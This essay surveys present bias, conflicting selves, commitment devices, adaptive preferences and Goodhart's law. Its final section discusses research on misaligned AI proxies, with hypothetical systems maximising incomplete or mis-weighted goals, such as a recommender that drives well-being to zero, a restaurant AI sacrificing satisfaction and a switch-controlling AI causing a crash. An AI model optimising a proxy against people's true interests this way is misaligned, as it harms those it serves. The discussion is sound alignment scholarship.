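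Becker and Murphy claim that a smoker looks ahead and that she agrees with her own earlier plans, so she never needs protection from herself. Gruber and Kőszegi accept that there is strong evidence against the second claim, because real smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit and look for ways to control themselves. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), they explain why this matters for taxes. If smokers carry out plans they agree with, the government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to other people. If smokers regularly break plans they would rather keep, a tax could also protect them from harming themselves.

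### Selves who disagree

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz described people who break their own plans. He treated a person as a sequence of selves, each choosing for one moment and with its own view of how much the future matters. He showed that if the weight a person gives a later day depends only on how far away it is, the person's plans will stay consistent only if each further day of delay reduces that weight by the same proportion.

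Impatience alone does not make a person inconsistent. Suppose an impatient man halves the value of everything for each day he has to wait. On Monday he can choose between 10 units of utility on Tuesday and 15 on Wednesday. He values them at 5 and 3.75, so he plans to take the 10. On Tuesday he values them at 10 and 7.5, so he keeps to his plan.

In 1997 David Laibson applied a different pattern to saving. A person values what she gets today in full but reduces the value of everything later by an extra factor, β, however much later it comes:

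value today = *u*(today) + β × [*d* × *u*(tomorrow) + *d*² × *u*(the day after) + …]

She is consistent if β is 1 and has present bias if β is lower. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used the same formula in 1968 to describe how one generation might treat its descendants.

Suppose a woman has a β of 0.5 and no other impatience, so *d* is 1. She faces the same choice as the man:

| When she decides | 10 on Tuesday | 15 on Wednesday | What she prefers |
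|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | To wait for the 15 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | To take the 10 |

On Monday both rewards are in the future, so β reduces them equally and she prefers the larger one. On Tuesday β reduces only the 15, so she takes the 10. If she expects this, she may agree on Monday to give up as much as 5 of the 15 units to remove Tuesday's choice. Giving up more would leave her with less than 10. If she doesn't expect it, she will plan to wait for the 15 and then be surprised when she takes the 10.

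The same formula describes the woman's preferences on Monday and Tuesday, but it measures time from the present, which has moved by a day. If we write her preferences as a ranking of dated outcomes, such as "10 on Tuesday", we need a different utility function for each day. Economists often model her choices as a game between her selves on different days, in which each self tries to predict what the next will do.

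Present bias is easy to confuse with other reasons for taking a smaller reward now. Someone may have an unexpected bill to pay, or may doubt that the later payment will arrive. Many experiments have asked people only once, comparing their choice between today and tomorrow with their choice between two later dates. Yoram Halevy pointed out in 2015 that a difference between these choices doesn't prove anyone would break a plan. To show that, a researcher must ask the same person about the same two dates, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrives.

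Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger did this in 2015, and estimated a β of about 0.97 for money but only about 0.9 for boring tasks. The difference makes sense, because people can borrow or save, so they need not spend money on the day they get it, but they have to do tedious work at a particular time. Both figures are far above the 0.5 in the example, although stronger temptations may produce a stronger bias.

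Advisers often side with Monday's self because she was not yet influenced by the immediate reward. This is plausible for a smoker who is glad a year later that someone stopped her, but less plausible for a man who always plans to work next weekend and never regrets going to the beach instead. When two selves have different ideals, neither has to be weak-willed, and choosing between them is even harder.

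### Whose preferences count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that the man she married no longer exists. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to let him cancel the document.

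If the middle-aged man is in some sense a different person, he cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man. Parfit thought personal identity could come in degrees. The main objection is that the older man still seems to be the person who made the arrangement. He remembers signing it and has the same name, and people can normally release others from promises made to them. Sympathy for socialism may also influence our judgement. If a selfish young man had made his wife promise never to let him give anything to charity, few people would think she should hold him to it thirty years later.

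The nobleman at least knew both sets of values well enough to compare them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that such a comparison is sometimes impossible. A woman deciding whether to have a child cannot know what it would be like for her until she has one, and having one may also change what she cares about. Paul compares this to deciding whether to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one recommends it, but they judge it by a vampire's values. Paul argues that the woman cannot give the outcome a utility because she doesn't know what it would be like, so she cannot calculate which choice has the higher expected utility.

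The usual objection is that she can learn from other people. Suppose studies of similar women suggest a 70% chance that she would come to value being a parent at 10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −5. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which she can compare with the value of remaining childless. Other people's reports can be better guides than imagination. In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's rating of the man than from his photograph and profile.

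Paul replies that a woman who bases such a personal decision on statistics gives up making it from her own point of view. This claim is weaker than saying she cannot decide rationally. Even if the objection is right, she must still choose between her present values and those she would have as a mother. If she hates the idea of motherhood now but would love it later, good information about the future doesn't settle which attitude she should follow.

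In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, give each a weight, and choose the option with the highest weighted total of their utilities. If she is uncertain what her future selves will value, she averages over the possibilities. This gives her a single function for making decisions, even though no single function describes her preferences at every age.

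Applied to Parfit's nobleman, with invented numbers, the method looks like this:

| | Young self | Older self | Total with equal weights of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep the land | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The total favours giving the land away. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit of each utility function open. We can double all the older man's numbers without changing any of his preferences, and keeping the land then scores 6, the higher total. The same problem prevents us from comparing the holiday-choosing woman's utilities with her neighbour's. We could solve it if we found something that mattered equally to both of the man's selves, such as a month of toothache, and measured everything else against it. However, we would have to assume that toothache mattered equally to both, because their choices could not confirm it.

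Pettigrew also has to say where the weights come from. He thinks many different weightings can be rational, and that past selves may deserve some weight when a person benefits from sacrifices they made. Yet people rarely feel bound by every wish they once had. A woman who wanted to be an astronaut at seven doesn't usually think this gives her a reason to apply now. If her present self sets the weights, she may set them differently next year, and her plans could become inconsistent again. If we count every year equally, the nobleman's forty years as a conservative will outweigh his ten as a socialist.

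Adding up the utilities of different selves becomes stranger when a choice creates the preferences it satisfies. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes anyone who takes it wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. It has no side effects and will always be plentiful. Someone who took it would satisfy a very strong desire every day for the rest of her life, so by a simple total of utilities she should start. Most people would refuse. Using Pettigrew's method, one could justify refusing by giving little weight to the selves who want the drug. The reason for doing so would be that their desire does not seem worth having, which can't be inferred from their utilities.

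## How far can people choose what they value?

Most people would refuse Parfit's drug because they don't want to become people who want it. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Harry Frankfurt made such preferences central to his account of free will in a 1971 essay, which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Frankfurt imagined three men with the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug but also wants not to, and he wants to act on the second desire. He always takes the drug anyway, so he can sensibly say that the force that makes him take it is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. The third man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may think hard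 about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether to want it.

The second-order preferences that matter most to Frankfurt are about which desire should lead to action. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to lead her to take it.

In Frankfurt's view, a person's will is free if he can have the will he wants. Neither addict's will is free, because each would take the drug whether or not he wanted to act on his desire for it. But the willing addict takes it freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt adds that the willing addict may be fully responsible for taking the drug even if someone else deliberately made him an addict.

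In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority. It only adds another desire to the conflict, without showing which one is really the person's own. An addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins. He would then need a third-order desire to choose between them, and so on without end.

Frankfurt had foreseen this problem and argued that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one desire. A man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work need not ask whether he wants to want that. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. In 1987 Frankfurt compared the commitment to deciding to stop checking a sum. We could keep checking for ever, but it is reasonable to stop once we are confident we would get the same answer.

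The comparison is only partly convincing, because a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone is confident of it. People can also be confident because of how others have shaped them. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson suggested that the citizens in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might have all the second-order desires that Frankfurt requires.

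Watson instead distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, although he sees nothing good in doing so. His values are the aims and principles he would defend when calm and not deceiving himself. They are mostly about what to do, and his wish to be rid of a desire usually follows from them. This distinction explains why some desires have more authority than others, but not what makes a person's values their own if someone else instilled them. Watson conceded that his theory shares this problem with Frankfurt's.

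### Rankings of rankings

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He remarked that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen saw this as progress but objected that it doesn't settle what a person should do when the two conflict. He proposed that people also rank their rankings.

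Suppose a woman can spend her break smoking, walking or reading. She could rank these activities in six ways, and she may prefer some rankings to others. An unwilling smoker acts on a ranking with smoking at the top but would rather have one with smoking at the bottom. A willing smoker acts on the same ranking and prefers it to the others. The two women make the same choices in every break, so the same utility function fits both, and only their rankings of rankings differ.

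We could number the six rankings in order of preference, which would give each woman a second utility function. This would not answer Watson, because a woman might also be torn between two ways of ranking her rankings. But it does suggest looking for evidence that a smoker pays to change her behaviour or her desires, which an unwilling smoker may do but a willing one has no reason to.

### Making it costly to give in

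People can try to control what they do, the situations that trigger their desires, or the desires themselves. A smoker could bet a friend £100 that she won't smoke, stop going to the bar where she always wants a cigarette, or try to lose her taste for tobacco. The bet doesn't weaken her craving but makes it more expensive to act on.

Deadlines with penalties work the same way. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) studied 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course. One class chose their own deadlines and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They could safely have set all three deadlines for the last day of the course, since they could still hand papers in early, but only 27% did. The other class had evenly spaced deadlines and got higher grades, averaging 88.8 compared with 85.7.

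Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students to find errors in three dull texts and randomly assigned each student evenly spaced deadlines, a free choice of deadlines, or a single deadline at the end. Students with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, and those with a single deadline found the fewest.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and did not get this result. About 90% of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, but the three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, lateness or pay. Many people never handed in their work. The original researchers no longer had the instructions, so Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the materials, and the two experiments may have differed in ways that mattered. But they also noticed that the earnings reported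 in the 2002 article do not match its payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money.

Deadlines can even make people less likely to finish a task. In a 2011 experiment that Hyndman and Bisin describe, Nicholas Burger and colleagues offered people $95 to study for 75 hours in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they had weekly targets. There is much stronger evidence that people want deadlines than that deadlines help them.

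Commitments about money have a better record. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a special savings account. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no extra interest. Even so, 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group.

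In 2010 Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a similar contract with smokers in the Philippines. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. She got the money back if she passed, and the bank gave it to charity if she failed. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. The whole group offered it, including those who declined, was three percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the contract helped only the people who signed it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

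These contracts require people to predict how strong their temptations will be. In 2020 the economist Anett John reported an experiment in which Philippine bank clients designed their own savings plans and chose the penalty for breaking them. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who signed up broke their plan and paid the penalty. John suggested that many had chosen a penalty too small to change their behaviour, in which case they would have been better off without the contract.

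### Avoiding temptation

In 2012 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues asked 205 adults several times a day for a week what they desired at that moment. The participants acted on 70% of the desires they did not try to resist and 17% of those they tried to resist. Resistance seems to work fairly often. Yet people who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported resisting less often than others, apparently because fewer of their desires conflicted with their goals.

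Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht found something similar among 159 students in 2017. Those who reported more temptations during one week had made less progress towards their goals by the end of the term, but how hard they tried to resist made no difference. Temptation may not have been the cause, since a student who doesn't care much about her chemistry course will probably find her phone more tempting while she studies.

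Angela Duckworth and colleagues avoided that problem in 2016 by randomly assigning university students to strategies. They told some to change their surroundings, for example by putting their phones out of sight, and others to resist temptation when it came. A third group got no advice about strategy. A week later, the students who had changed their surroundings reported more success with their study goals than either other group. The students rated their own success, though, so some may have overstated it because they had followed a sensible plan.

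### Preferring a smaller menu

Ariely and Wertenbroch mention dieters who choose a restaurant with a less tempting menu so that they won't order crème brûlée. An ordinary utility function over dishes cannot represent this preference. Under such a function, a menu is only as good as its best dish, so adding a dish can never make the menu worse.

In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a utility function for menus. Each dish has a value *u*, which is how good the diner thinks it is when she is calm, and a value *v*, which is how tempting it is at the table. The value of a menu is

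(the highest *u* + *v* on the menu) − (the highest *v* on the menu).

She orders the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. The difference between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the dish she orders is the effort of resisting. Suppose fruit has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 1, and crème brûlée has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 4:

| Menu | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Fruit | 11 − 1 = 10 |
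| Fruit and crème brûlée | Fruit | 11 − 4 = 7 |
| Crème brûlée | Crème brûlée | 10 − 4 = 6 |

She orders fruit from either of the first two menus, but the second is worth 3 less to her because she has to resist the crème brûlée. If the crème brûlée's *v* rose to 8, she would order it, and the second menu would be worth only 6. A diner who had present bias but lost nothing by resisting would avoid the second menu only if she expected to give in.

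We could keep the ordinary utility function by treating "fruit after resisting crème brûlée" as a separate dish, but then we could explain any preference between menus. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory rules some preferences out, because it requires that a combination of two menus be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one.

Séverine Toussaert tested the theory in a 2018 experiment by giving people a tedious task and the option of reading a story instead. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have the option, although they expected to resist it. Almost all of those who were then given the option anyway did resist. Some people therefore seem to find resisting temptation a burden even when they succeed.

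Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini pointed out in 2009 that the rule about combined menus can fail. A dieter may not know whether she will crave something sweet or something salty. She might cope with a menu of fruit and cake, or of fruit and crisps, but find a menu with all three worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula doesn't allow this, because it counts only the most tempting dish.

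### Changing a desire

People can sometimes change a simple taste by changing their habits. In 1982 Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman measured how much salt a small group of young adults liked in soup and crackers before and during five months on a low-salt diet. The dieters came to prefer less salt, while a control group did not. The smoking contract may also have weakened some people's cravings, but we can't tell from a urine test, which shows only whether someone has smoked.

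Watson thought this kind of control had a limit. A person may cultivate an appetite because she thinks it worth having, but once she has it, it can persist whatever she later thinks of it. He compared this to jumping from an aeroplane.

Deliberately acquiring a value is harder to explain. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued that people cannot create themselves, because someone who chooses new values based on her old ones is only working out what she already valued, and someone who chooses them for no reason acquires them arbitrarily. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard replies that people can learn to value things gradually. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class, perhaps rewarding herself with chocolate to keep listening, because she suspects that classical music is worth more than she can yet hear in it.

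Callard says that such a student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one she knows is incomplete and hopes to replace with a better one. She cannot fully explain why she should listen to a symphony, but each month of listening helps her explain it a little better. This differs from Paul's example of becoming a vampire, where a person jumps from one set of values to another. The student can check along the way whether the music is living up to her hopes.

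One objection to Callard's account is that the learner's hopes may be mistaken. A recruit to a cult may also trust his teachers, sense that he doesn't yet understand, and find the doctrine more compelling each month. If Callard judges the change by the values he ends up with, she has to approve of it. To judge whether those values are good, she needs a standard that doesn't come from him. Her account describes how people learn to value something, but it gives them less help in deciding when to stop trying.

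### Wanting only what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes concludes they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called the result an adaptive preference. The fox's desire changed without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting something out of reach is frustrating. Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what she can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He thought character planners tend to see more good in the options they have, while people with adaptive preferences tend to think less of the options they lack.

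Events can change people's opinions this way quite quickly. In 2018 the psychologist Kristin Laurin reported that San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before. They had no obvious new evidence about the ban, but they now had to live with it.

Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who measures well-being by whether people get what they want. Sen often cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were probably no healthier. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little. Some may have been reluctant to complain to an official, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Either way, anyone relying on their answers would have concluded that the widows needed less help than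 the widowers.

Elster suggested testing a preference by making the missing option available. If the fox wants the grapes again as soon as someone lowers the branch, his opinion of them depended on not being able to reach them. If he tried them once and found them sour, he should still refuse.

### Which changes are a person's own?

Suppose the graduate who was torn between law and the clarinet chooses music, but no orchestra will take her, so she becomes a lawyer. Ten years later she loves the law and no longer wants to play professionally. This could have happened in several ways. She might have set out to love the law by taking difficult cases and talking to lawyers who found the work fascinating. Her interest in music might have faded without her noticing. Or she might have taken a pill, if one existed, that makes people love whatever job they have.

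| Test | Worked at it | Didn't notice | Took the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she glad to love the law now? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did she want to change beforehand? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did she come to love it by learning what is good about it? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Would she have let the change happen if she had seen what was causing it? | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The first test is close to Frankfurt's and is too easy to pass. She would pass it even if her employer had secretly put the pill in her coffee. The second test rules out the secret pill, but also harmless changes. Suppose a man hears jazz by chance at a friend's house and falls in love with it. He had no earlier wish to like jazz, yet hardly anyone would say that his taste is not his own.

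Callard's account suggests the third test, which explains what seems wrong with the pill even when the graduate takes it willingly. Her love of the law doesn't depend on anything she has learned about it, so it would survive even if the work were pointless. The fourth test comes from John Christman, who argued in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. This test rules out the secret pill and allows the jazz. Its weakness is that someone brought up to be submissive might not resist anything.

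Elster would test this by offering her a place in an orchestra. If she accepted at once, her love of the law probably depended on having no alternative. If she refused, we would learn less, because after ten years she might be badly out of practice and have a mortgage to pay. Even the graduate who worked at loving the law did so only because no orchestra wanted her. Elster would still call this character planning, because she knew what she was doing and why.

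The third and fourth tests work best together. The change is more her own the more she understood what was happening to her, could have stopped it, and learned about the work along the way. By that standard, the change is most her own when she works at it. The pill and the unnoticed change are harder to rank, because she chose the pill but learned nothing from it, while she learned something about the law during the unnoticed change without choosing it.

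## When does maximising one value make things worse overall?

People usually have several values, which compete for their time and money. A utility function that included them all would be hard to write down, so people and organisations often maximise something simpler. Schools try to raise test scores because they care about education, and governments try to raise national income because they care about welfare. Test scores and national income are proxies for true utility, the function that captures everything the person or organisation cares about. An omitted attribute is something that true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out.

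In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law, and people now usually take it to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law doesn't specify when a proxy will fail or how much harm it will do. Several researchers have tried to answer those questions with mathematical models.

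### What happens to omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a designer who gives a machine an incomplete goal, called a proxy. In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a minimum value, and more of any of them is better. Each attribute uses up limited resources, so beyond a certain point nobody can increase one without reducing another. The proxy depends on only some attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as resources allow.

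Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Raising revenue from 0 to 1 uses one unit of resources, but raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

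The best possible result is 5 of each attribute, which uses all 100 units and gives a total of 20. But community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and diversity is not easy either, so the designer tells the software to maximise revenue plus quality.

Suppose the software reaches 7 each for revenue and quality and 1 each for diversity and well-being, which uses all the resources. Letting well-being fall to 0 would free one unit of resources, enough to raise revenue to about 7.07. The proxy would go up, so the software has not yet maximised it. Similarly, reducing any omitted attribute that is above its minimum doesn't lower the proxy, and it frees resources that can raise it. If the software ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum.

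For the website, this means revenue and quality each get about 7.07 and the other attributes get nothing, for a total of 14.1. The total would be 17.3 with three attributes in the proxy and 10 with only one.

The total does not have to fall all the way. Suppose the website starts with plenty of diversity and well-being (6 each) but little revenue or quality (2 each). This leaves 20 units of resources unused. The software might use those up first and then cut diversity and well-being equally:

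| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together. After the midpoint, each unit of diversity or well-being given up adds less than one unit of revenue or quality, and the gain keeps shrinking. The last step in the table raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers true utility by almost 2.

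### Worse than what?

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum need not leave anyone worse off. The website's total in the table falls from 16 to 14.1, but if the website had started with 2 of each attribute, a total of 8, maximising the same proxy would have raised the total to 14.1. Stopping earlier would still have been better, because the software could have raised revenue and quality to about 6.8 each while leaving the other two attributes at 2, for a total of 17.6.

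Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that maximising any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth illustrates this with an example in which true utility is happiness (*x*) plus beauty (*y*), the proxy is happiness alone, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. If beauty cannot fall below 0, maximising happiness raises it to 4.25, and the total is also 4.25. If beauty could fall to −100, happiness could rise only to 4.32, but someone maximising happiness would accept that exchange, and the total would be about −96.

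This theorem depends on a condition called compactness. For any given level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources allow, ignoring the attributes' minimums, must be finite in extent and include its own edges. Going far enough in any direction must therefore lead to a state that is either worse than the given level or needs more resources than are available.

Neth rejects compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. It guarantees harm only if some attribute can fall far enough, and in practice the attribute's minimum may prevent that. For example, if beauty cannot fall below 0, a person who starts with 2 of each attribute goes from a total of 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy leaves her slightly better off.

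Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never fall below 0, every affordable state has a utility of at least 0, and those states extend without limit because attributes can always fall further. Yet proxies can fail even when utility has a lower bound. Neth rescales the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Maximising happiness still leads to the same state, which is still worse than the same alternatives, but compactness no longer holds. Without risk, only the order of the numbers matters, as with the holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, so it is odd for the explanation to depend on anything else.

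He proposes two conditions instead. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so under this condition it cannot lead to the best state. The website meets this condition, since its best state has 5 of everything.

Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, and no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing that significance, the department will end up worse off.

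Maximising a proxy is guaranteed to make things worse if Actual Balance holds, but it can also do so when the condition fails. The website that starts at 16 does not meet the condition, because it could reach 17.3 with no community well-being by dividing its resources equally among the other three attributes. Maximising the proxy makes this website worse only because it drives diversity to zero as well. A website would meet the condition if it started with 3 each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.

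A critic might complain that Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to show, because if every state without significance is worse than the present, a process that removes all significance will obviously make things worse. The condition is still useful because people can often judge whether it holds without measuring true utility. The department only has to ask whether any number of worthless papers could be better than what it has now. Neth notes that the ranking of states need not be complete, so the graduate who could not rank law and the clarinet could still apply the condition to her own life.

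Neither condition shows how soon the harm will come. In the table, true utility peaks when the proxy has already made more than half of its total gain, so a designer who stopped there would have good reason to be satisfied with the proxy.

### Including everything at the wrong rates

A proxy can include every attribute and still fail if its trade-off rates are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give an example in which true utility is 2*a* + *b* and the proxy is *a* + 2*b*. Suppose *a* and *b* can add up to at most 10. Maximising the proxy then gives 10 of *b* and none of *a*, for a true utility of 10, when 10 of *a* and none of *b* would have given 20.

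Cross and colleagues consider efficient states, in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. They prove that if the possible states are bounded, each efficient state is the best one according to some proxy that rises with every attribute. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but it could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

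Such a proxy at least avoids waste, because it always leads to an efficient state. In the example with *a* and *b*, every efficient state has a true utility of at least 10, so no proxy that rises with both attributes could do worse than that. Such a proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is efficient, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but "not terribly natural".

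The example also makes small errors look more dangerous than they often are. When both utility functions are sums and the resources can be exchanged one for one, the best choice is to put everything into one attribute, so a small error can reverse the choice. On the website, each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last, so the choice changes gradually. If the proxy gives revenue twice the correct weight but is otherwise correct, the total falls only from 20 to 18.9. If it gives revenue ten times the correct weight, the total falls to 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 from the proxy that ignored diversity and well-being. Including more attributes therefore does not always make a proxy better.

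Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that matches people's values for nearly every state of the world. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, because they would crash. A proxy might match these values for three of the four settings but give the crash a value of 1, so maximising it would cause the crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and a mistake about just one of them could be enough to cause a crash.

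When the world varies continuously instead of having a fixed number of states, any test that tolerates even slight disagreement between a proxy and the true function will let some disastrous proxies through. To prove this, Cross and colleagues take the true function and add a very narrow spike at its lowest point, tall enough to become the new maximum. The resulting proxy matches the true function almost everywhere, but maximising it leads to the worst possible state.

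These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist but do not show that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they admit that the spike is not particularly natural. To calculate a probability, they would need to know how often a given training method produces each possible proxy. They suggest that training may favour simple functions, which would probably make an isolated spike rare. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so a general preference for simplicity does not determine the probability.

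### Is human value fragile?

Cross and colleagues took the idea of fragility from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that human value has many dimensions, and that losing just one could make the future worthless. He claimed this about more than one dimension, but not about all of them.

One of his examples is a mind that has all our values except a dislike of boredom. It might find the best experience available and repeat it for ever. Another is a mind that values discovery but not conscious experience, and fills the universe with discoveries that nobody enjoys.

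The omitted-attribute theorem supports part of this argument because it explains why a powerful optimiser might remove something that its goal leaves out. But it does not show that the result would be worthless. In the website example, leaving out one attribute reduces the best possible total from 20 to 17.3, a 13% loss that is far from catastrophic.

The result is very different if we multiply the attributes instead of adding them. The best state is still 5 of each, now with a utility of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. If the software maximises the sum of three attributes, the fourth falls to zero and so does true utility. Any starting point with a little of everything would have been better, even 2 of each, which has a utility of 16. Neth's Actual Balance condition therefore holds almost everywhere when the attributes are multiplied.

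Yudkowsky's thesis is therefore partly a claim about how human values combine. Consciousness plausibly works like a factor in a product, since it is hard to see what would be good about a universe in which nobody felt anything. Losing music or sport would be sad but would leave a great deal of value. His examples are good reason to think that some attributes are essential, but they don't show how many are, or how likely a proxy is to omit one.

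The thesis also requires an optimiser powerful enough to push an attribute to its minimum. If several people or organisations with different goals compete for the same resources, perhaps none of them could do this. A proxy that would ruin the world if one unopposed machine maximised it might do only modest damage if others could resist.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Resource limits are only one reason why a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that chooses players by height alone, and we can extend the example to all four:

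| Variant | What goes wrong | On the basketball team |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains random error, so a high score is partly luck | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player |
| Extremal | The proxy's usual relation to the goal breaks down at extreme values | The tallest man in the world may have an illness that makes it hard to run |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | The coach gives his players thicker soles |
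| Adversarial | Other people respond to the proxy for their own purposes | Candidates lie about their height |

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. Suppose a coach scores candidates on a trial game, and each score is the sum of skill and luck. If skill and luck follow bell curves with the same spread and an average of zero, a candidate who scores 30 has an expected skill of only 15. The coach should expect the top scorer to be less skilled than the score suggests, but should still choose that candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant think no imperfect proxy can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to handle, because the coach can allow for luck when interpreting the scores. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of an earlier version of the list, questions whether Goodhart's original law was about this effect.

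In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is extremely large, and the danger is greater when such gaps are common.

For example, suppose a website ranks restaurants by their number of recommendations, and a few owners have bought thousands of fake ones. If these restaurants are of average quality, a diner who avoids the bottom half of the list will still eat better than one who picks at random. But a diner who insists on the very top of the list will find only restaurants with fake recommendations, so she will eat worse than if she had been less selective.

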